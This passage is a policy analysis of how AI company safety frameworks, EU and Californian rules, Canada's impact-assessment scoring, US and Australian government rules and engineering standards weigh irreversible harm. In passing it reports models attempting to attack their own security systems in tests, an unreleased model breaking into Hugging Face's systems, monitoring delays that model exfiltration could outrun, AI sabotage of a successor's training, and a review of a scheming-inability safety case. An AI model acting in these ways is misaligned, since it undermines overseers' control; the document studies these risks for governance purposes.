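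The omission matters more for a danger outside the four specified risks. Suppose the same model could help a small group take permanent control of a country's institutions. The code gives concentration of power as an example of a risk that providers should consider, and this provider might identify the risk as systemic partly because nobody could reverse the takeover. But the provider could then rate the risk "moderate", choose a lenient limit and release the model without considering irreversibility again.

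Under California's SB 53, the weapon danger would probably count as a catastrophic risk, because the model would be giving expert-level assistance and an attack could easily kill more than 50 people. Even if an epidemic lasted for months, the deaths would come from one release of the virus, so they should meet the "single incident" condition. The permanent seizure of power might not count if it happened without many injuries or much property damage.

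The two sets of rules also treat a bad assessment differently. Under the EU code, a provider may go ahead with a model only if the provider judges the risks acceptable. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and summarise its assessments by the time it releases the model, but doesn't set a level of risk at which the developer must hold the model back.

SB 53 and the EU code also differ on model theft. The developer can't get every copy back, so the loss of control may be permanent before anyone is hurt. Under SB 53, the theft itself counts as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report, only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU code requires the developer to report the theft even if nobody has been injured.

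## Do AI companies' safety frameworks consider recoverability?

The EU code and the state laws let developers set their own capability thresholds, so much depends on companies' own safety frameworks. OpenAI considers whether something can be undone when it chooses which risks to track, Anthropic does so in one of its thresholds, and Google DeepMind does so when it recommends how well to protect a model from theft. None of them rates recoverability for every risk.

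METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such frameworks. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, Google DeepMind published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, and OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun. No new version seems to have appeared by early December.

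| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a risk gets on the list | It must meet five criteria | The company judges which potential harms are the worst | The company judges which risks could be severe |
| What defines a threshold | What a model can do | What a model can do, or how people use it | What a model can do, or has done |
| What follows | Safeguards before release, and at the top level during development too | Planned safeguards and a public risk report | Safeguards, a review before release, and a recommended level of security |
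| Where irreversibility appears | One of the five criteria | One of four thresholds | Some of the reasons for security levels |

### OpenAI's test for choosing risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks whether AI can help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means that nobody could cause the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021.

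A risk meets the last criterion if people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or if the harm is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy. This is broader than a test of permanence, because an immediate harm qualifies even if it can be remedied.

| | A remedy is feasible | No remedy is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| People feel the harm at once | Meets the criterion | Meets the criterion |
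| The harm develops slowly | Does not meet it | Meets the criterion |

A cyberattack that blacked out half a continent would meet the criterion even if engineers restored the power within a week. The release of a virus whose victims died months later would also meet it, because nobody could undo the release. The criterion therefore depends more on whether anyone has time to intervene than on whether victims can recover. It still helps with slow, permanent harms, which a test based only on speed would miss.

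OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but finds OpenAI's argument unconvincing. Journalists and courts may be able to correct a false belief that an AI system has spread, but that would not remedy the harm if the belief had already helped to install a government that nobody can remove. OpenAI does have risk tiers for manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with the EU code and California's law.

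OpenAI also leaves a risk off the list, even if the harm would be permanent, when it can't yet measure the AI ability behind the risk. It studies AI systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown as a "research category", without setting thresholds, and does the same for nuclear and radiological weapons.

Once a risk is on OpenAI's list, irreversibility has no formal role in the thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, for example, a High model could help people with basic technical training make known threats. A Critical model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human help. The two levels differ in how new the danger is, regardless of how long the damage would last. OpenAI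 mentions that society would have few safeguards against a new pathogen, but this is part of its explanation of the risk and isn't a condition of the threshold.

A High model needs security controls during development and usually needs safeguards against misuse before release. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

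### The first model to reach the Critical level

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached that level for cyberattacks. It had already paused some training for two weeks after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical but judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released Astra two days later.

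OpenAI supported this judgement with test results. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another test, models were tempted to attack the security systems around them instead of solving a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases, and Astra never did.

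These figures measure how often a safeguard fails, not whether anyone could repair the damage afterward. OpenAI did not give repairability as a reason for or against release. But it did keep some ability to change course by giving a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities first, and by running monitoring that can stop suspicious activity automatically.

Monitoring protects better against some harms than others. In its research systems, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. An hour's delay does little damage if an AI agent is deleting files that have backups, but it could be far too long if the agent is copying a model to a server outside the company.

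### Anthropic's threshold for irreversible sabotage

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to making irreversibility part of a tier. One of its four thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage making a later global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely.

This threshold concerns an irreversible increase in the odds of a catastrophe. Suppose an AI system secretly tampers with the training of its successor and raises the chance of a later disaster from 1% to 3%. Nobody has been hurt yet. If staff find the tampering, they can retrain the successor and bring the chance back down, but otherwise the added risk remains. Anthropic accordingly notes that irreversible sabotage would generally mean unnoticed sabotage. A threshold like this suits rare, permanent harms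 because it applies before the harm occurs, when it may still be preventable.

Anthropic doesn't mention reversibility in the other three thresholds. One covers help with known chemical or biological weapons for people who have, say, an undergraduate science degree. Another covers new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The last covers AI that can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic may have had permanence in mind when it chose them, since it reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

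Crossing a threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the original 2023 policy, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For sabotage, the industry recommendation is a strong argument that AI systems will not carry it out. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it. Its own plan is to publish reports on its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained.

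Anthropic defends the change by pointing out that the total risk depends on every developer. If one careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful set the pace of development. The argument is reasonable, because a pause achieves little if a competitor soon causes the same permanent loss. But every company can use it to excuse its own risk. If five developers each add a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, each can call its share small, although together they create a yearly chance of nearly 5%. Anthropic requires its board and an independent trust to approve a decision that relies heavily on comparison with other developers. This makes the argument harder to use but doesn't limit the total risk.

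### How Google DeepMind uses the chance of recovery

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. The company identifies risks and analyses their characteristics to decide which could be severe, but the framework doesn't list criteria for this decision as OpenAI's does. For each area, it defines "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm.

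Recoverability is part of the reasoning about how well developers should protect a model from theft once it reaches one of these levels. The security scale comes from the research organisation RAND, and higher numbers mean protection against more capable thieves.

| Ability | Recommended security level | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Some defences are hard to build, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the model |
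| Helping with major cyberattacks | 2+ | Automated defences and society could adapt after a theft |
| Manipulating people at scale | 2+ | The harm develops more slowly, and social defences could work |
| Substantially speeding up AI research | 3 | A theft could have long-lasting consequences |
| Fully automating AI research | 4 | A theft could be catastrophic if there is no effective defence |

Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind uses the prospects for recovery to justify a looser or stricter requirement. But the probability of theft can cancel the effect. Google DeepMind considers some weapons much harder to defend against than cyberattacks, yet it recommends the same security level for both because it thinks the people likely to benefit from a model's help with weapons couldn't steal the model. The company can also adjust its recommendations, for instance if rival models with the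 same abilities have weaker protection.

When Google DeepMind judges whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable for release, it may consider how often related events have happened and how bad they were. Safeguards can be weaker if the data suggest that few people attempt a type of misuse. This makes sense for fraud, which has so many opportunities to occur that a low count is informative. But for a rare, permanent harm, anyone would expect an empty record until the disaster happens. OpenAI, by contrast, accepts in a footnote that new risks may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

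The article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the stronger security but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Outsiders would therefore struggle to check how much weight the company gave to a clean record.

### Publishing a model and having it stolen

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters) or a thief steals them, the developer can't recall them. Anyone with a copy can also try to remove the model's safeguards.

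All three frameworks deal with theft separately from ordinary misuse. OpenAI requires security controls when a model reaches the High threshold in any of its three areas, even if it has no plans to release the model. For AI that speeds up AI research, security controls are the only safeguard that the High level triggers.

Anthropic recommends that developers show that neither theft nor ordinary use of their models would make catastrophe significantly more likely. It recommends precautions against opportunistic thieves for models that help with known weapons, and security at roughly RAND's level 4 for models that help with new weapons or automate AI research. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its own security standards, partly because few employees could steal a model. That reason concerns the probability of theft and doesn't address its permanence if one of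 those employees succeeds.

The frameworks give less attention to the publication of model weights. OpenAI's table of thresholds has no separate entry for it, and Anthropic's policy sets no special test for it. Google DeepMind's framework is the most informative on this point because Google publishes the weights of some models, such as its Gemma series, and keeps others on its own servers.

Google DeepMind's framework normally requires a model that has reached a critical level to have the recommended security or an adequate substitute. The company can waive this requirement if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". But before any external release, it must still judge that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. It acknowledges that people who have the weights may be able to remove those safeguards, so the open release of a dangerous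 model should be hard to justify under this test.

Even so, this doesn't set a stricter test for a step that nobody can reverse. Weighing benefits against risks compares publishing the weights with not publishing them. It leaves out offering the model on the company's servers for a year before publishing the weights, which would let the company withdraw the model while people learn what it can do.

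### What counts as severe harm?

Google DeepMind's thresholds refer to "severe" harm, but its framework never defines the term. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that reviewers encountered this problem when they assessed one of the company's safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one argued that Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Six reviewers from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

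The safety case didn't define severe harm or explain why it left out lesser harms. In other work, Google DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and had left it to society to decide which ones qualify. The reviewers replied that society hasn't agreed on this, so the company has to specify what its argument covers. They could not review the case without a definition, so they defined severe harm themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

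OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, at least a hundred times the reviewers' threshold. A $10 billion loss would be severe under the reviewers' definition but not under OpenAI's. Neither definition considers how long the damage lasts, though the deaths they include are permanent.

The reviewers' own examples show how easily the meaning can shift. To show that severe harm doesn't require great skill at deception, they cite a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty code, though that loss is less than half the reviewers' own minimum.

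These examples also weaken the safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that an AI system would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight would stop anything less stealthy. But at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital, a single change reached an important system without anyone hiding it, and the usual checks failed. The reviewers add that an AI system could also do damage in stages, by weakening a company's defences so that a later model can exploit them. This is close to the sabotage described in Anthropic's threshold.

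### What capability thresholds catch and miss

A capability threshold depends on whether a model can do something dangerous. The probability of harm also depends on how many people will try to use the model that way, whether safeguards stop them and whether their plans succeed. OpenAI could respond to Astra's abilities once it could not rule out the Critical level, without first estimating how often someone would attack a power network.

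As under the EU code, a low estimate of the chance of an attack can't move a model out of a tier that depends only on capability. But it can justify weaker protection within the tier, because companies consider probability when they choose safeguards. OpenAI evaluates how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place, and Google DeepMind evaluates whether the increase in likelihood is acceptable.

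Some capabilities can also fall between a company's thresholds. Suppose the general-purpose model can help a trained biologist recreate a known virus, but can't help anyone with less training. It would miss OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which concerns help for beginners, and its Critical threshold, which covers help for experts only when the threat is new. It would probably miss both of Anthropic's weapons thresholds for similar reasons. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to people with low to medium resources, so it might cover the model. OpenAI may have a good reason for the gap, since experts could often recreate known viruses without AI. But none of these classifications depends on whether survivors of the disease would recover.

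Other harms don't require any special ability. A model with modest skills could cause a failure like CrowdStrike's if a company let it update important software without proper checks. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as acceptable for release. Anthropic's sabotage threshold is better in one respect, because it includes how much people rely on a system and what the system can access, but it still wouldn't cover accidental failures.

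The medical tool also falls outside all three frameworks. It would permanently deafen about ten patients a year, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The companies say that other policies deal with smaller harms, and keeping a framework for catastrophes short is reasonable. But a company can then follow its framework without ever considering an irreversible injury to one person.

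### Should companies set numerical limits?

A company could instead set a limit on the risk itself, such as at most a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that its model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people. At present, the companies promise to make risks "acceptable" or to "sufficiently minimize" them, and an outsider can't tell whether that means one chance in 100 or one in a million. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly complains that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance and so don't commit the company to much.

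A numerical limit would also show how good the safeguards need to be. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a deadly pathogen, and a model raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. Without safeguards, the model adds about a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that one of them succeeds. To meet the limit of 1 in 10,000, the safeguards have to stop 90% of the attempts, and the company could test whether they do.

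The main objection is that nobody can estimate these quantities reliably. If the model raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, safeguards that stop 90% of attempts leave a risk ten times the limit, and the company would need to stop 99%. Past attacks can't show which figure is right. Google DeepMind says that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Ord and colleagues showed that the chance that an argument is wrong can be much larger than the small probability it produces. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

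Capability thresholds also require judgement. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Someone also has to decide where to set each threshold. That decision reflects a view about how much risk is tolerable, and stating the tolerable risk as a number would at least make that view explicit.

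A company can combine the two approaches by using a risk limit to set its capability thresholds and decide how strong its safeguards must be, and by publishing the assumptions behind both. It can then keep a model in its tier even if a new risk estimate is lower. This preserves the protection against optimistic guesses about rare events and lets outsiders check the assumptions. Anthropic has moved partway toward this, since it says its new risk reports quantify risk across all its deployed models.

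A numerical limit would still need to account for whether the harm can be reversed. A limit on the chance of losing more than $1 billion would not distinguish between an outage like CrowdStrike's, after which companies could restore their computers, and the permanent destruction of an ecosystem.

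## How do government purchasing and use rules score lasting harm?

Unlike the three AI companies, Canada's federal government asks about reversibility for every system it assesses and gives each answer a set number of points. Changing the answer from "reversible" to "irreversible" seems to add only 3 points to a score that can reach 169, even though Canada describes its top tier as the one for irreversible harm. US federal agencies classify AI by the kind of decision it affects and don't use points. A pilot scheme in Australia used a grid of likelihood and consequence.

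### How Canada describes its levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets duties for departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It covers systems that departments buy or build, including simple rule-based programs as well as AI. It does not cover national security systems or pure research. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 institutions.

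The benefits-triage tool would fall under the directive. The medical tool probably wouldn't, because advice about a dose isn't normally an administrative decision. The general-purpose model would be covered only when officials used it to help decide cases. The lasting harms that matter most here are therefore those that follow from an official decision, such as a family losing its home after being wrongly refused benefits.

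The directive has four impact levels. The table compares how its 2023 text and a draft revision describe the effects of decisions at each level. The draft revision appears in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

| Level | Share of maximum score | 2023 text | November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | Easily reversible and brief |
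| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | Likely reversible and short-term |
| III | 51–75% | Can be difficult to reverse, and ongoing | Difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | Irreversible and perpetual |

The government's scoring guide of May 2026 refers to section numbers that don't match the draft's, so the government must have changed the draft before adopting it. The guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, still lists duration and reversibility among the factors that affect a system's level, along with the system's context and data. An earlier edition gave reversibility and expected duration a bigger role, as the criteria that distinguish the levels.

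Under the 2023 text, software at Levels I and II can make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The department's most senior official must also approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system.

### How the points add up

The level depends on a questionnaire score, not on the descriptions. A department adds up the points for its answers and divides the total by the maximum. The current version has 65 risk questions in six areas.

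| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | |

Two of the impact questions concern permanence, covering whether the effects of the decision are reversible and how long they will last. In published assessments made with an earlier version of the questionnaire, "reversible" scores 1 point and "likely reversible" scores 2. Effects that are "most likely to be brief" score 1, and effects that may last for months score 2. If the two remaining answers to each question score 3 and 4, as this pattern suggests, going from "reversible" to "irreversible" adds 3 points, or 1.8% of the current maximum. Going from the mildest to the worst answer on both questions adds 6 points, or 3.6%,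 while each level spans about 42 points.

By comparison, a department using the earlier version scored 4 points if its system exchanged data with other IT systems, and another 4 if it drew on several sources of data. Connecting a system to a second database therefore added more points than making its effects permanent.

Reporting that a system's effects are very severe, irreversible and perpetual isn't enough to place it in Level IV, the level for "irreversible and perpetual" effects. A system that got the maximum score in the whole impact area and on the single question about the type of decision, but scored nothing elsewhere, would total 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. Real systems always score some points in other areas, but this one would need about 26 more to reach Level III and about 68 more to reach Level IV.

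### A worked example

Canada's employment insurance programme gets about 300,000 requests a year to recalculate a benefit, usually because an employer has sent in new information. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model that predicts whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Staff can close the cases where the model predicts no change and concentrate on the others.

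The department answered "reversible" and "brief", which scored 1 point each. The system's total of 30 points, 18 of which came from questions about data, put it in Level I.

The maximum at the time was apparently 126 points, not 169. The evidence is another assessment made with the same version, which earned a deduction for good safeguards with 37 safeguard points. Departments need 80% of the available safeguard points to get the deduction, and 37 is just over 80% of the old maximum of 46 but less than half of the current 77. On the old scale, the insurance system's 30 points come to 23.8%.

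If the department had answered "irreversible" instead, the total would have been 33 points, or 26.2%. That would have moved the system up to Level II, but only because its score was already near the boundary. With a starting score of 20, the same change would have left it well inside Level I. If scores were spread evenly across the current scale, a 3-point increase would move about 5% of systems up a level.

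At the higher level, the department would have had to get at least one outside expert to review the system, tell the public that the system was in use, and give people an explanation when it refused them a benefit. None of this was compulsory at Level I, where a general published explanation was enough.

The lack of notice also affects whether mistakes can be reversed in practice. In the worst case the department describes, a person is owed more money but the model marks their claim as unchanged. Officers check a random sample of the closed cases, and will recalculate a claim if the person asks about their file. But the model works on terminated or dormant claims, so many of these people have no reason to ask. By answering "reversible", the department helped keep the system at a level where it didn't have to notify them. The 2024 draft would have required notice at every level.

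### What departments accept as reversible

Departments answer the questions about their own systems, and they tend to take "reversible" to mean that an official can change the decision. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from the federal immigration department (IRCC), covers two tools that sort work permit applications and approve the eligibility of routine ones. The department answered that the stakes of these decisions were very high, which scored 4 points, and that their effects were reversible, which scored 1. It explained that people can reapply within 90 days of a refusal and can ask the Federal Court to review it.

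A worker who reapplies and gets a permit still won't recover a job that the employer has given to someone else in the meantime. The department's better argument for its answer is that the tools never refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, because an officer makes every negative decision. The department also acknowledged that some effects could linger, and scored 2 points instead of 1 for duration.

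PSPC, the department that handles federal employees' pay, completed an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases. It rated the impacts "likely reversible" because staff can amend an incorrect transaction. That is reasonable for an error staff catch quickly, but amending the payroll isn't a full remedy for an employee who has missed rent payments because of one.

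The insurance department was asked to justify its answers about reversibility and duration, but its response discusses reducing officers' workload and mentions neither. The department still received its points for those answers. A second assessment of an employment insurance system, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, also lists "reversible" and "brief", although that system replaces a human decision. Four assessments are too few to show how departments answer in general, but they show that a department can get the lowest score without establishing that anyone would be restored to their earlier position.

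Some of the directive's other duties make reversal more practical. The 2023 text requires departments to document their systems' decisions and, when they buy proprietary software, to keep every version the supplier releases. These records give officials a better chance of finding the people affected by a fault discovered years later. The 2023 text also requires departments to offer whatever options exist for challenging a decision, and the 2024 draft would also have required those options to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". For a family waiting for benefits, a quick challenge may keep the loss temporary.

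### Unlikely harms and unknown answers

The wording of some questions has a similar effect to multiplying by a probability, although the questionnaire doesn't ask for one. Departments have to say what the impact on people's health, rights or finances "will likely be", and one of the options for duration is that effects are "most likely to be brief". These questions are about the typical case. An official scoring the medical tool, which deafens one patient in 100,000, could truthfully answer that it will likely have little or no impact on health, because that is true for the other 99,999. The question about reversibility doesn't include the word "likely", so a careful official could still answer "irreversible", which would add 3 points.

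A department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. If nobody has studied whether a system's effects can be undone, the department records them as reversible. This contradicts the theory of quasi-option value, under which not knowing whether a harm is permanent is a reason to be more careful until someone finds out. The instruction probably does little damage on facts that officials can look up, such as who collected the data, but it does more on questions about rare harms, where the answer is usually unknown.

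Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and must review it regularly after that. This lets them resolve answers they had marked as unknown, if someone investigates. But a rare harm may not appear for years, and the scoring doesn't reward departments for investigating.

Good safeguards can also cancel out the points for permanence. A department that earns at least 80% of the available safeguard points can deduct 15% from its risk score. For any system with more than 20 risk points, that deduction is larger than the 3-point difference between "reversible" and "irreversible". For example, it would lower a system's score from 48 points (28% of the current maximum) to 40.8 points (24%), moving the system from Level II to Level I.

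The safeguards that earn these points include testing data for bias, keeping an audit trail, consulting other departments, protecting privacy, and having a process for people to challenge decisions. Testing for bias can prevent a permanent harm. Most of the others help officials discover and correct a mistake, which is valuable when correction is possible, but the deduction is 15% whether or not the mistake can be corrected. In the pay department's case, the deduction lowered the score from 54 to 46, but both scores are in Level II on the old scale.

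### The case for adding up points

Outsiders can check Canada's method, which is the best thing about it. Departments have to publish their results, and the published assessments list the points for each answer. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the online version of the questionnaire, is open source, and anyone can fill it in. A critic can change one answer in the insurance assessment and see how the result would have changed. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google DeepMind can do the same with those companies' decisions about a model's safeguards.

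Defenders can also argue that permanence counts for more than 3 points, because a permanent harm usually scores high on other questions too. A decision that ruins someone's life is likely to involve very high stakes and to affect their rights, dignity, health and income.

The insurance assessment can test this. Suppose the system's effects were irreversible and perpetual (adding 6 points), the stakes were very high (adding 4), and the impact on people's rights, dignity, health and finances was at the top of the scale instead of the bottom (adding 12, if the top answer to each scores 4). The total would rise from 30 to 52 points, or 41% of the old maximum. So the defenders are right that the related questions add much more than the reversibility question. But the system would still be in Level II, where software may decide without a person, and would have the same score as the immigration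 department's work-permit tools, which can only approve applicants.

The argument is even weaker for permanent harms that are narrow or rare. A system whose only serious effect is destroying an irreplaceable document may score high on the reversibility and duration questions and low on all the others. If the harm is rare, the questions about likely impact won't capture it.

The weights may still suit the directive's main purpose, which is to keep official decisions fair, lawful and open to challenge. The use of personal data matters a great deal for that. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging how significant it is compared with the others. It could give permanence more points. However, an answer would have to be worth about 42 points to guarantee that it moved a system up a level, and a weight that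 large would effectively be an override rule.

### High-impact AI in the US government

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued memoranda M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. M-25-21 creates a single category of "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, health and safety, or critical infrastructure.

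An agency doesn't add up a score, so one serious effect is enough to make a system high-impact. Using little personal data or connecting to few databases can't take a system out of that category, though it could lower the system's level in Canada. But the definition doesn't distinguish a significant effect that lasts a month from one that lasts for life. The benefits tool would probably be high-impact because it affects access to a government programme, and the medical tool would also be high-impact if a federal hospital relied on it to set doses. The same minimum duties would then apply to both.

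Those duties include testing the system before use, assessing its impact, monitoring it, training its operators and making sure people can intervene. Agencies must also give people affected by a decision timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An appeal is the right remedy for someone whose benefits have stopped, but it can't restore a patient's hearing, so nearly all the protection for the medical tool has to come from testing and human oversight. An agency could respond by testing the medical tool much more thoroughly, but it doesn't have to classify the two systems differently.

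Agencies must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices. Their chief AI officers can waive a requirement in some circumstances, such as when complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights. This exception exists because withdrawing a system can also do harm.

M-25-22 addresses a different kind of reversibility, the government's ability to change suppliers. It tells agencies to avoid depending on one supplier by negotiating contracts that let them take their data elsewhere and keep the knowledge they need to run the system. Keeping that choice open has quasi-option value. A welfare agency that can replace a faulty benefits tool within weeks will harm fewer people than one tied to it for five years. But these contract terms do nothing to restore people the tool has already harmed.

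### Australia's likelihood and consequence grid

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency took a third approach in the AI assurance framework it piloted with federal agencies in 2024. Officials rated the likelihood and consequence of each harm on a list that included discrimination, loss of privacy, and harm to people or the environment. A matrix combined the two ratings into a low, medium or high risk. If every risk was low, the agency using the framework could stop there. Otherwise it had to complete a longer assessment, which included questions about whether people could challenge decisions influenced by AI.

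This design avoided one weakness of Canada's. A single medium rating was enough to require the longer assessment, however low the other risks were, so an official couldn't offset a danger to health with a good score on privacy.

But the matrix had only two scales, so permanence could count only as part of the consequence. It also had the problem Cox identified with the bottom row, where a harm could get a low rating because it was rare, even if nobody could repair it. The likelihood also depended on how many uses the official considered. Staff could fairly call the medical tool's injuries rare if they assessed it for one hospital, but not if they assessed it for all 500. The questions about challenging a decision came only in the longer assessment, so an agency that had rated every risk as low could begin using a system without answering them.

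## How do engineering safety rules treat permanent injury?

Engineers have been writing rules for rare, serious accidents for much longer than AI regulators have. Australia's grid could give an irreparable harm a low rating because it was unlikely. Several engineering rules prevent this in different ways, but one well-known standard does little to prevent it.

| Field | Rule | Role of irreversibility | Result |
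|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | ISO 13849-1 risk graph | Divides the two grades of severity | The safety controls must be more reliable |
| Medical software | Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation | Override rule, shared with death | Highest device class |
| Aircraft | Single-failure rule | Implicit in severity, which depends on deaths | No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely |
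| Nuclear plants | Practical elimination | Indirect, through whether emergency measures could contain a release | Designers must rule the accident out |
| US defence | MIL-STD-882E | Part of severity | A higher severity category, but a matrix sets the final rating |

### Machinery

ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery* (2023), is an international standard for the parts of a machine's control system that protect people, such as a light curtain that stops a press when someone reaches into it. For each protective function, the designer chooses a required performance level from a (least demanding) to e (most demanding). The higher the level, the less often the function is allowed to fail in a dangerous way.

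Designers often find the level with a risk graph, a branching diagram with three questions. SICK's *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)*, a guide from a company that makes industrial sensors, lists them:

- Would the injury be slight and normally reversible, or serious, meaning normally irreversible or fatal?
- Are people exposed to the hazard rarely and briefly, or often and for long periods?
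- Can people avoid the hazard under some conditions, or is that scarcely possible?

Suppose workers reach into a packaging machine many times an hour to clear jams, and a part inside moves too fast for them to pull a hand away. If the part is a padded arm that causes bruises, the designer follows the reversible branch to level c. If it is a blade that can cut off a finger, the designer follows the irreversible branch to level e, even though the other two answers are the same.

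| Exposure and chance of avoiding harm | Normally reversible injury | Normally irreversible injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, avoidable | a | c |
| Rare, scarcely avoidable | b | d |
| Frequent, avoidable | b | d |
| Frequent, scarcely avoidable | c | e |

Irreversibility always raises the requirement by two levels. Level c allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours, and level e allows at most one per ten million hours, so the limit for the blade's controls is 30 times stricter than the limit for the padded arm's. An irreversible injury never gets a lower level than a reversible one. Even if workers rarely go near the blade and can easily avoid it, the level is c, the same as for the most frequent and least avoidable bruising.

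Irreversibility is technically part of severity here, but it works almost like a separate axis because it alone separates the only two grades, so no other feature of the injury can outweigh it. The disadvantage of having two grades is that a lost fingertip and a death get the same one. The word "normally" can also lead to a rare permanent harm being missed, since a fall that usually causes bruises but occasionally breaks someone's neck could be graded as reversible.

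Since the standard's 2015 edition, a designer who can justify a low probability of the hazardous event may also reduce the level by one, for example from e to d for the blade. The *Safety Guidelines Poster* (2018) from Wieland, which sells safety components, omits this step because the standard "provides no methods to justify it". A designer who follows the poster therefore keeps the stricter level.

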